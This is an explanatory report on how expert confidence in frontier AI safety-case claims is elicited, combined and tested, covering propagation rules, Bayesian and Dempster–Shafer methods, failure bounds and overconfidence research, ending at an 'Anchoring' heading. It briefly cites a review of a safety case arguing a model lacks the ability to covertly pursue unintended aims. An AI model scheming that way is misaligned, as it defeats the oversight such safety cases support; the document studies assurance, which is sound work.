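# Expert confidence in safety claims: how the numbers are elicited, combined and tested

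## Safety arguments and the confidence attached to their claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write similar arguments about security and other critical properties, and all of these, including safety cases, are called assurance cases. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

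Almost every safety case leaves some doubt, so people who have to act on one ask experts how sure they are, often as a percentage. Confidence here means an assessor's probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining experts' judgements as probabilities or ranges.

Safety cases have been applied to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, largely since 2024. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers could use a safety case to decide whether to deploy a system, and regulators could use it to check compliance. Writing the argument down also makes gaps in a risk assessment easier to find, and developers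 can still choose whatever methods suit the system.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest that a confidence figure could help a developer judge when it has done enough safety work, compare rival arguments, and explain the risk of deployment to others. The first use matters most for systems of low or moderate danger, where less than the maximum effort may be acceptable. The most dangerous systems probably warrant maximum effort whatever the figure.

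Published practice falls short of these hopes. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's public argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. They found no analysis of how much confidence the claims needed, and they could not tell whether the argument had played any part in the decision to deploy the model.

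### An example: taking a system offline within a day

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument is easier to make for known kinds of attack, because the developer can test whether the model helps with them. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so the template relies on watching for new attacks after release and withdrawing the model if one appears.

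Barrett and colleagues expanded that part of the template with hypothetical details. In their version, the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline. This limit matters because, in another branch of the argument, an AI-enabled attack would do no more than $1 billion of harm in seven days.

Each of these statements is a claim, meaning a part of the argument that is either true or false. Three smaller claims support the seven-day claim. One is about detecting attacks, another is about revising the safety case, and the third is that the developer will take the system offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

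The claim about taking the system offline within a day is a leaf claim, meaning that evidence supports it directly rather than through other claims. The evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, the developer's procedure for withdrawing the system. A test in calm conditions supports the claim only if a real emergency would go the same way, so the argument includes the side-claim that the test represents real-world conditions. A side-claim is a stated condition that must hold for a step in the argument to be sound.

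A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. In this example, the defeater is evidence that staff will not follow the protocol under pressure. Goemans and colleagues give a reason to take it seriously, which is that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down or pull it from the market.

A defeater can challenge a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. If a company had already refused to withdraw a dangerous model, that history would count directly against the claim. A faulty clock in the test would make the evidence less reliable. If management announced the test a month ahead, the results might be accurate but still a poor guide to a surprise emergency, in which case the inference fails. Developers can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or openly accept it as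 a residual doubt once they have judged its risk small enough.

Two notations for drawing such arguments recur in this literature. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) links claims to their support through explicit argument steps. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has more symbols, but its core elements translate easily into CAE. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, equate GSN's goals with claims, its strategies with arguments and its solutions with evidence. A diagram in either notation shows the reasoning but does not provide a confidence figure. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) identifies the lack of any defined way to obtain one as a general gap in notations such as GSN.

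Feakins and colleagues object that the cyber template links evidence directly to the broad claim of no risk from novel attacks, without the argument that should connect the two. Their larger complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment, whereas other industries build the case from the start of design and maintain it until the system is retired. A percentage attached to a badly built argument would have the same faults.

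### A probability inside a claim, and confidence in the claim

A safety argument might claim that a shutdown system "fails less than once in 10,000 demands", where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. An assessor who has read the test reports might be 95% confident that this claim is true. The 95% is separate from the failure probability in the claim, and it can change while the claim stays the same, for instance when someone finds an error in the test equipment.

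The stronger the claim, the less confidence the same evidence justifies. If the developer weakens the claim to one failure in 1,000 demands, confidence in it should rise. An absolute claim, such as "the system poses no cyber risk", is the hardest to be confident about.

They can also work together. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, consider an argument whose top claim is that a system contains no fault capable of causing a critical failure. A system without such faults cannot fail critically, so

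P(failure on a demand) = P(failure on a demand, if faulty) × (1 − confidence that there is no fault).

Suppose assessors are 90% confident that there is no such fault, and testing shows that a faulty system would fail at most once in 100 demands. The overall probability of failure is then at most 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Without the assessors' confidence, testing alone would have to establish that figure, which would take much more testing. Under aviation guidance, catastrophic failures should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. If any faulty system is assumed to fail, the formula then requires 0.999999999 confidence that there are no faults, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "completely implausible". They treat the formula as a simplification because a full version must separate two kinds of uncertainty.

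Specialists distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty in the world. A shutdown system with a known failure rate of one in 10,000 will still fail on some demands, and no amount of study will reveal which ones. Confidence in a claim concerns epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the world, such as whether the failure rate really is one in 10,000. More testing can reduce this kind of uncertainty.

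An assessor who gives the offline-within-a-day claim 80% may therefore think that the company's executives would either always comply or always find a reason to wait, and be 80% confident that they would always comply. The figure need not mean that the assessor expects the developer to comply in eight emergencies out of ten.

### Three ways a figure enters a safety case

The most direct way is to put the number inside the claim and argue for it, as with the 10,000 demands. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this wherever a decision needs a quantity, because the number then needs an explicit justification, such as a statistical theory of random testing. Goemans and colleagues declined to do this for their top-level claim. They thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI, and that connecting test results to such a threshold would suggest a rigour the field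 did not have.

A figure can also come from a standard. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, grades development work by level. Together with the governing regulations, it treats Level A as suitable where the probability of failure on demand must be no more than one in a billion, and Level D as sufficient for one in a thousand. In aviation, a demand usually means an hour of operation. A manufacturer who follows the relevant level can therefore cite the number without deriving it. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no equivalent standard, so its developers cannot yet get a figure this way.

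The remaining approach is to assess the finished argument from outside. Someone judges how likely its claims are to be true, either in one overall judgement or claim by claim, with a calculation to combine the results. The resulting figure expresses confidence in the argument's conclusion, not a failure rate, even when both happen to be 99.9%. Most of the figures that experts supply for AI safety claims would have to be of this kind. Even when a claim contains a number, someone still has to judge whether the claim is true.

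### Where the number for a leaf claim comes from

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method limits an argument to five kinds of step and calls for deductive reasoning wherever possible, meaning that if the lower claims and the side-claim are true, the higher claim must be true. But logic cannot turn an observation into a claim about something else. For example, it cannot get from the measurement "the test took five hours" to "the developer will take the system offline within a day", which is a forecast about people under commercial pressure.

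The missing quantity is P(C|E), the probability of the claim C given the evidence E. Occasionally it is easy to estimate. For example, if the claim is only that a model scored below a certain mark, and the evidence is a checked record of the score, P(C|E) is close to 1. For the offline claim, someone has to judge the probability, because there is no record of past AI emergencies from which to calculate a frequency.

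Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, helps to organise that judgement. Take an assessor who begins at 50%, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that a company willing to withdraw its model would pass the test 95% of the time. An unwilling company would pass almost as often, say 90% of the time, because a drill costs it nothing. A pass then moves the assessor only to

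0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

If the test had meant cutting off paying customers, so that an unwilling company would pass only 20% of the time, the same result would have raised confidence to about 83%. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. But the 95%, the 90% and the 20% are also judgements, and Bayes' rule can only keep them consistent with one another, not make them correct.

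P(C|E) may also be high mainly because the assessor was nearly certain of the claim before seeing the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, therefore compare the claim's probability before and after the evidence. One of their measures, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of P(C|E)/P(C). They let experts answer in words, and count "neutral" as 0.5 and "confident" as 0.9. A move from neutral to confident gives 0.26 in base-10 logarithms, which they describe as "rather lukewarm".

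Barrett and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 has no process for eliciting probabilities from experts and no threshold for sufficient evidence. It leaves both to practitioners, presumably because they depend on the system and the stakes. To elicit the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues used a version of Delphi, a method in which a panel answers in several rounds, with language models as the panellists. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, who reviewed DeepMind's safety case, asked whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true. They reported verbal grades such as "weak confirmation" instead of point estimates because they judged that the inputs were too subjective and that the items of evidence overlapped.

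Hafver and colleagues raise the related worry that a reader given only the number 0.8 can't tell whether it rests on many recorded incidents or on a hunch, and that this difference is lost once the number is used in a calculation.

### Calibration and the Brier score

One can still check whether a person's probabilities deserve trust by measuring calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose an assessor gives ten forecasts an 80% probability each. If eight come true, the assessor is well calibrated on that set. If only five do, the stated probabilities were too high.

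The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. In the example of ten forecasts at 80%, eight successes give a score of (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16. Five successes give 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

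An assessor can be well calibrated without knowing much. The assessor with eight successes gave all ten forecasts the same probability, which did not help identify the two that would fail. Someone who put 95% on the eight and 20% on the two would have scored 0.01. For a safety decision, being able to tell sound claims from unsound ones may matter more than getting the average right.

Ten forecasts are also a small sample. A perfectly calibrated assessor who says 80% will, by chance, see six or fewer of the ten come true about one time in eight. The problem worsens at the high confidence levels that safety arguments need. If an assessor says 99% and the true rate is 95%, all ten forecasts will still come true about 60% of the time, hiding the error.

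Barrett and colleagues explain confidence using a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20. The forecaster can attach 95% confidence to the next such prediction, provided that the past is a guide to the future. The forecaster has a long record of predicting sunshine, but an assessor of the offline-within-a-day claim has no record on that question, so any record must come from other questions whose answers are already known or soon will be.

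## Theory: how numbers for single claims combine into one for the whole argument

People deciding whether to deploy a system need to know how far to trust the top claim, but experts usually give figures for the claims at the bottom. Propagation means calculating confidence in a higher claim from confidence in the claims below it. The method used determines how good the experts' figures have to be. It also requires judgements about how the claims relate to one another, and those judgements can change the answer more than the figures do.

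### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Barrett and colleagues tried two rules on the seven-day claim in their cyber example. The claim allows one day to detect an attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the system. For illustration, they assumed that the evidence justified confidence of 0.6 in the detection claim, 0.9 in the revision claim and 0.8 in the withdrawal claim.

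Each of these figures also depends on a side-claim. Confidence in the side-claims is 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and multiplying each figure by the confidence in its side-claim gives 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56.

The developer meets the seven-day limit if all three claims are true and no time passes between the steps. If the claims are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that all three are true is their product:

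0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22.

This is the product rule. Any doubt about delays between the steps lowers the result further. But the higher claim could be true even if a lower one is false. A developer that took two days to detect an attack but only three to revise the safety case would still finish in time. The rule leaves out such cases, so its result is a cautious estimate.

The other rule, the sum of doubts, starts from the ways in which the argument could fail. At least one of the lower claims must be false for that to happen. The probability of this cannot exceed the sum of the separate doubts, because the sum includes every possible failure at least once and counts a case with two false claims twice. Therefore

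confidence in the higher claim ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts below it).

Here the doubts are 0.52, 0.19 and 0.44, which add up to 1.15, so the formula gives a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0. A result of 0 means that the figures guarantee no minimum probability above 0, not that the claim is false. The probability that all three claims are true also cannot exceed the lowest of the experts' three confidence figures, 0.48. It could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.48 until someone judges how the claims are related.

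The sum-of-doubts bound holds whether or not the claims are independent. It is exact when the doubts are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two of the claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues incorrectly write that it is exact when the doubts are independent. If two claims each have a doubt of 10% and are never false together, the chance that at least one is false is 20%. If they are independent, they are both false 1% of the time and the chance is 19%. If they are always false together, the chance is 10%.

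### What 95% confidence at the top requires

Someone has to assess seven components in this small fragment: the evidence for three claims, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delays. Barrett and colleagues calculated how much confidence each would need for the seven-day claim to reach 95%. If all seven have the same value p, then

- by the product rule, p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927
- by the sum of doubts, 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.9929.

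To reach 95% confidence overall, both rules require about 99.3% in each of the seven components. They nearly agree because two components will rarely both fail when doubts are this small. There is little room for trade-offs, since if one component is at 95%, the other six must be certain.

Barrett and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult to reach such confidence in any of the fragment's claims, given the gaps in understanding of frontier AI. A complete safety case is far larger than the fragment, and if it had 100 equal components, each would need about 99.95% confidence.

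Small errors in the experts' figures also compound. Suppose an expert gives each of the seven components 99.3%, so the product rule gives 95% for the whole argument. If claims this expert rates at 99.3% turn out true only 97% of the time, the product should be 81%. A short calibration test would probably miss an error that small. With each component at 90%, which many people would call confident, the product is 48%.

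### Why Bloomfield and Rushby replaced both rules

Both rules come from Assurance 2.0, but its creators, Bloomfield and Rushby, no longer recommend either for general use (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). Under both rules, confidence falls at every level of the argument, so the top claim of a large case always gets a very low figure. The shape of the argument also makes little difference to the total. For example, two tests that check each other's results lower it just as much as two unrelated assumptions do.

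Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the problem to a difference between logic and probability. In a sound argument, every subclaim must be true, whatever its purpose. But subclaims may deal with different problems or with the same problem in different ways, and these two cases should affect confidence differently. The new method therefore starts from "concerns", meaning scenarios in which the higher claim would be false, and calculates how much of the total concern the subclaims together remove.

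**Diverse subclaims** address the same concerns by different means. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a developer wants to show that software contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, doubt remains only where both fail:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5%.

They then multiply this by their confidence in the side-claim that the methods really are diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 0.9 × 0.995, or just under 90%. This is hard to accept, because testing alone gave 95% and adding static analysis should not lower confidence. If the two methods overlapped completely, confidence should drop back to 95%, not to zero. Allowing for this gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

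Multiplying doubts can also exaggerate confidence if both figures include the same initial belief. If the assessor was 80% confident before seeing either result, for example, the 95% and the 90% both include that 80%. Bayes' rule counts it only once and gives 97.7% for the two results together, assuming they are independent given the truth about the code. The remaining doubt of 2.3% is more than four times the 0.5% from multiplying doubts. Whoever elicits the figures must therefore specify whether each figure describes the strength of one method or the assessor's whole opinion.

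**Partitioned subclaims** cover separate parts of the problem, such as different hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby weight confidence in each by its share of the risk. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone and 10% from everything else. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, which gives

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905.

This weighted average is correct if exactly one of the three situations will arise and the weights are their probabilities. The 90.5% is then the chance that the system copes with whichever situation arises. But the claim in a safety case is often that the system copes with every hazard. Confidence in that claim cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the three figures, so the average is too high.

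**Sequential subclaims** each rely on the one before. Their probabilities are still multiplied, but each one after the first must be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby put the seven-day example in this group because its revision claim covers the five days after an attack has been detected, and so already assumes detection. They conclude that the product, about 0.22, is exact. This is true of the chance that all three steps meet their own limits, provided that the experts answered the conditional questions. For example, an expert judging the withdrawal claim should assume that detection and revision went to plan. The new method therefore does not raise the figure for the AI example.

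Bloomfield and Rushby apply their rules to one set of three confidences, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the higher claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation unknown | 1 minus the sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product | 0.612 |
| Sequential | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, using two conditional figures | 0.761 |
| Separate parts, equal weights | Average | 0.85 |
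| Separate parts, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| Same concerns, complete overlap | Highest figure | 0.9 |
| Same concerns, independent methods | 1 minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150. Raising the experts' confidence in every subclaim by five percentage points would have increased the product only from 0.612 to 0.727. The relation between the claims therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the claims themselves. If that relation is unclear, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying the alternatives and investigating further if the difference matters.

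### Methods that ask experts for more

A Bayesian network handles more complicated relations. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which. Experts give a probability for each quantity that depends on no others. For every other quantity, they fill in a table with an entry for each combination of values of the quantities it depends on. A claim that depends on three others, each true or false, needs eight entries, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

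Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with software testing. Even their simplest network needs nine probabilities to relate four quantities: whether the specification is correct, whether the system is correct, whether the tests pass, and whether the "oracle" that decides if a test has passed is itself correct. Exploring the network showed that the oracle, which the original argument had assumed was correct, was a weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air" the numbers in this example, and they see more value in exploring the relationships between the quantities than in the numbers themselves. They also argue that software cannot derive such a network from a safety argument, because the argument does not record these dependencies.

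In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve ways of calculating confidence. One technique, based on Bayesian networks, takes a lot of work because it requires nine input probabilities and a conditional table for every reasoning step, and a full argument might have thousands of steps.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets experts leave some of their belief unassigned. An expert might assign 0.6 to a claim being true and 0.1 to its being false, and leave 0.3 unassigned. Belief in the claim is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is one minus the belief that it is false, is 0.9. The unassigned amount helps distinguish an expert who has evidence on both sides from one who has hardly any evidence.

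The theory also has rules for combining evidence. In an example that Graydon and Holloway recalculated, an analyst assigns 0.7 for, 0.1 against and 0.2 uncertain to a fault tree analysis, which maps how component failures could combine. Test results get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Dempster's rule multiplies the numbers in every pairing of the two judgements and discards the pairings in which one is for and the other against. It then scales up the rest to total 1, which gives 0.815 for, 0.111 against and 0.074 uncertain. The uncertainty falls so much because the rule treats the two sources as independent. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details remain unsettled.

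Subjective logic builds on this approach. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, plus a base rate, which is the probability to assume when there is no evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, the 2026 proposal, gives a formula for turning counts into opinions. With r observations for a claim and s against,

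belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The single probability is the belief plus the product of the base rate and the uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, three observations for and none against give 0.8, as do 79 for and 19 against, but the uncertainty is 0.4 in the small sample and 0.02 in the large one. Reporting the uncertainty as well addresses Hafver and colleagues' concern about giving 0.8 on its own, at least where there are observations to count.

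The proposal also requires two opinions about every link in the argument, one on how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and one on how far to believe it if the premise is false. In the worked example, belief of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in three items of evidence leads to belief of 0.74, disbelief of 0.05 and uncertainty of 0.21 in the top claim. Even with total belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86, because every link adds a little uncertainty.

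All the numbers in that example are assumptions, and the proposal leaves the details of elicitation to other work. Its stated limitations are that larger arguments need more opinions and that evidence is often not independent, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. Such overlap is likely to be common in AI safety cases, where one set of evaluations may support many claims. A more elaborate method can represent the overlap only if someone can estimate it.

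### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway asked whether any of the twelve techniques could support a decision to put a system into service. Only two came with data from people, a student experiment and a survey. The rest relied mainly on worked examples with plausible results. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples, keeping the original weights and choices where they could, and found implausible results for nine techniques. They could not reproduce worked examples for two of the others, and the last had no suitable example.

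One set of counterexamples shows how an average can hide a serious problem. In an argument covering 21 hazards, formal proofs show that the developer has eliminated 20, and other evidence covers the last. Under the technique being tested, which uses Dempster–Shafer theory, support for the safety claim is 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises for one of the proofs, so that it proved nothing useful. They cut the support for that hazard from 0.8 to 0.05, but the total fell only to 0.765, which was still acceptable by the technique's own standard.

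Techniques that multiply the numbers for single claims have the opposite fault. In another example, assessors were certain that the developer had controlled four of 20 hazards, had very high confidence about 13 and had high confidence about three. The calculation gave "very low" confidence in the system. It gave similarly low confidence in a system where there was good evidence that one hazard was not under control. A threshold strict enough to reject the dangerous system would also reject the ordinary one.

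Results can also depend on how an analyst divides up the hazards. One technique scores claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied) and averages them. An argument with poor evidence for one hazard and strong evidence for nine others scored 1.85. When Graydon and Holloway redefined the nine as a single hazard, the score fell to 1.25, although the system and the evidence were the same. They report a larger fall, from 0.765 to 0.079, for the technique with 21 hazards, but this seems to be a slip, because they averaged three figures by dividing by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555.

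In a third kind of example, the output of a Bayesian network barely depended on a crucial input. The network's creators were 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete, and they calculated 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. The network still gave 86.4% when confidence in the list was 0.1%.

### Does checking soundness first solve the problem?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0 nobody calculates anything until assessors have judged the argument sound. Assessors would reject the subclaim with the faulty proof and have to correct the case before going on. They would also reject a hazard list in which they had 0.1% confidence. Even if they went ahead, Bloomfield and Rushby's method would multiply the 86.4% by their confidence in the list, giving about 0.09%.

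They call the example about dividing hazards contrived, because a real argument usually divides naturally. Their risk weights provide a better defence, because the weighted average stays the same if an analyst splits one hazard into ten and divides its weight among them. But the analyst must then choose the weights, and Graydon and Holloway found that the papers they reviewed gave almost no guidance on doing so.

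The soundness check deals with the extreme cases, but milder ones can pass it. Assessors must decide how much confidence is enough to treat a subclaim as true. Suppose they choose 90%, and the argument has 20 subclaims, one for each hazard, all at exactly 90%. Every subclaim passes, and the average is 90%. But if the subclaims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.9²⁰, about 12%.

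A weak subclaim can also go unnoticed among strong ones. With 19 subclaims at 99% and one at 90%, the average is 98.6%, although confidence that the system is safe from all 20 hazards cannot exceed 90%. Anyone who reads the separate figures will notice the weak subclaim, but a decision-maker who is given only the top figure may not. Bloomfield and Rushby want the separate figures used partly to identify claims that assessors accepted with less certainty than others.

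In the AI example, the detection claim has a confidence of 0.48, so it is more likely to be false than true. Under any reasonable threshold, assessors would send the argument back before multiplying the confidence numbers.

Assessors can also be wrong about soundness, and the calculated figure is conditional on their being right. Suppose the calculation gives 95%, assessors who call an argument sound are right nine times out of ten, and the conclusion is true half the time when they are wrong. Confidence should then be

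0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

The reply therefore works to the extent that people can recognise an unsound argument. Finding out whether they can would require a study of assessors, because it cannot be established by logic.

### From confidence to a failure probability

Sometimes a safety case needs the probability that a system will fail, but an expert can offer only confidence that this probability is below some limit. This problem arose in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because the backup system could support a stronger claim.

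In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe how people seemed to reason at one stage. If they were reasonably confident in a failure probability of one in 10,000, they would claim only one in 1,000 and treat that as true. The paper works out when this is safe.

Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case that fits this statement, the failure probability is y if the expert is right and 1, meaning certain failure, if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

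(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005, the bound is 0.0105, about 21 times that limit. Almost all of the bound comes from the 1% of doubt (x). Lowering the limit (y) barely helps, because the bound can never fall below x. To claim one failure in 1,000 on this basis, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in a limit of one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful by itself.

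Successful operation lowers the bound quickly, since one success rules out the possibility that the system fails on every demand. In the same example, ten demands without a failure reduce the bound to 0.00085, and 50 reduce it to 0.00057. The bound stays above 0.0005 however long the record is, unless the expert also allows for the possibility that the system has no faults. If the expert gives that possibility a 50% probability, 1,000 successes reduce the bound to 0.00019. The calculations assume that the demands are representative of real use and that the testers notice every failure.

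No such record supports the offline-within-a-day claim, because the relevant demand is a real emergency. An assessor who is 80% confident that the company will always comply, and can say nothing about what happens otherwise, has to allow for a 20% chance of failure in the next emergency.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Certain failure is often too pessimistic an assumption, because a system may be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, treat the risk in that case as a separate quantity. They were writing about very small estimates of very large harms, such as the chance of a catastrophe at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The overall risk is

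P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is right) × P(right) + P(harm if it is wrong) × P(wrong).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and in that case the risk is one in 100. The possibility of a mistake then adds one in 100,000 to the total risk, about 10,000 times the original estimate. Lowering that estimate to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total. Only a more reliable argument, or a reason to think the risk is low even if the argument is wrong, would help.

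Bloomfield and Rushby include the same formula, under the name "chain of confidence" reasoning, to estimate the effect of being wrong. Experts using it must estimate how likely harm is if the argument fails. The product rule and the sum of doubts cannot include this estimate. Bayesian networks and subjective logic can, although the 2026 example sets it to complete disbelief, so a false premise always makes the conclusion false.

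For AI, the chance of disaster if a safety argument is wrong could matter more than confidence in the argument. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in an argument that a model cannot cause a disaster. If the chance of disaster is one in ten when the argument is wrong, the 5% doubt adds a risk of one in 200. If that chance is one in 10,000, the added risk is one in 200,000.

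## Laboratory experiments on overconfidence and anchoring

Each part of the seven-part example argument needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole argument to reach 95%. Anyone supplying such figures would need to be able to tell 99% from 97%. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested how well people put numbers on their own uncertainty, mostly by asking students factual questions with answers the experimenter can look up.

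Overconfidence means giving ranges that are too narrow, or probabilities that are too extreme, for one's accuracy. Experiments have found more severe overconfidence in ranges than in probabilities, but an assessor of a safety claim usually has to give a probability.

### Ranges that are too narrow

The best-known experiment on ranges is by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who circulated it as an unpublished draft in 1969. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes its design and results. The participants were Harvard Business School students who already knew the basics of decision analysis. For each unknown quantity, one group gave a low value that they thought the true value had a 1% chance of falling below, a high value that they thought it had a 1% chance of exceeding, and three values in between. If the students had been well calibrated, the true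 value would have fallen outside the outer limits about 2% of the time. It did so in 46% of 880 judgements.

The students' 50% ranges were also too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa's report, as quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), states that twice as many true values fell outside these ranges as inside. Even when students gave the "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values, the true value fell outside their range 47% of the time.

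People set their ranges too narrow even when they had good data. In a 1973 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, 31 people received extensive historical figures with each question, such as eight years of quarterly price data for a question about the consumer price index. Their 98% ranges missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had used the lowest and highest past values as their range.

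Expertise did not help much either. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at a Californian university to estimate ranges for quantities relating to both the IT industry and the university. The two groups were about equally overconfident. On their own subject, people gave ranges that were centred closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

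Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, describes a test closer to safety work, in which expert engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before it collapsed. The predictions formed two clusters, and the actual height lay between them, outside the confidence limits of both. The test covered only one embankment, so it cannot show how often such engineers are wrong.

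Some of the error comes from how the question is asked. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked for 80% ranges in two logically equivalent ways. When people gave the range in one go, it contained the truth 39% of the time. When they gave each limit separately, as a value they were 90% sure the truth was above or below, the figure rose to 57%.

### Probabilities for a stated claim

Overconfidence shrinks further when people judge a statement that someone else has written. In another experiment in the 1976 review, one group of students gave 98% ranges for 20 quantities and missed 34% of the time. Another group judged the probability of statements such as "the population of Canada in 1973 exceeded 25 million". The ranges implied by those probabilities missed only 5% of the time. Each group had fewer than ten students, but *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports a similar result from two experiments.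 Overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given range contained the truth.

People may not believe their own ranges. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which participants gave ranges at a set confidence level, such as 90%. When participants were later asked how often those ranges would contain the truth, they gave much lower figures, such as 50%.

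In a safety case, experts judge how likely a given statement is to be true, so the 46% miss rate is a poor guide to the error in their confidence figures. But the probabilities people assign to statements are often too extreme as well. In typical experiments with general-knowledge questions, people who say they are 70% sure are right about 60% of the time, and people who say 90% are right about 75% of the time. Overconfidence is greater on harder questions.

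Correcting an error of that size, from 90% to 75% for each part, lowers the product for the seven-part argument from 48% to 13%. Lichtenstein and colleagues raised the same concern about a large American study of nuclear reactor risk, which assumed 5% and 95% limits for failure rates at each level of the analysis. They pointed out that if the ranges at every level are too narrow, the errors compound instead of cancelling.

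Some people judge their own uncertainty much better. Weather forecasters in two experiments gave 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature, and the actual temperature fell outside the range 27% and 21% of the time, close to the ideal 25%. In a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, thousands of forecasters were only about 3% overconfident, mainly in their most confident forecasts. Both groups made many similar forecasts and soon learned the outcomes. These conditions don't guarantee good calibration, since another group of weather forecasters in the 1976 review was badly overconfident about temperature and rainfall several days ahead.

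### Anchoring

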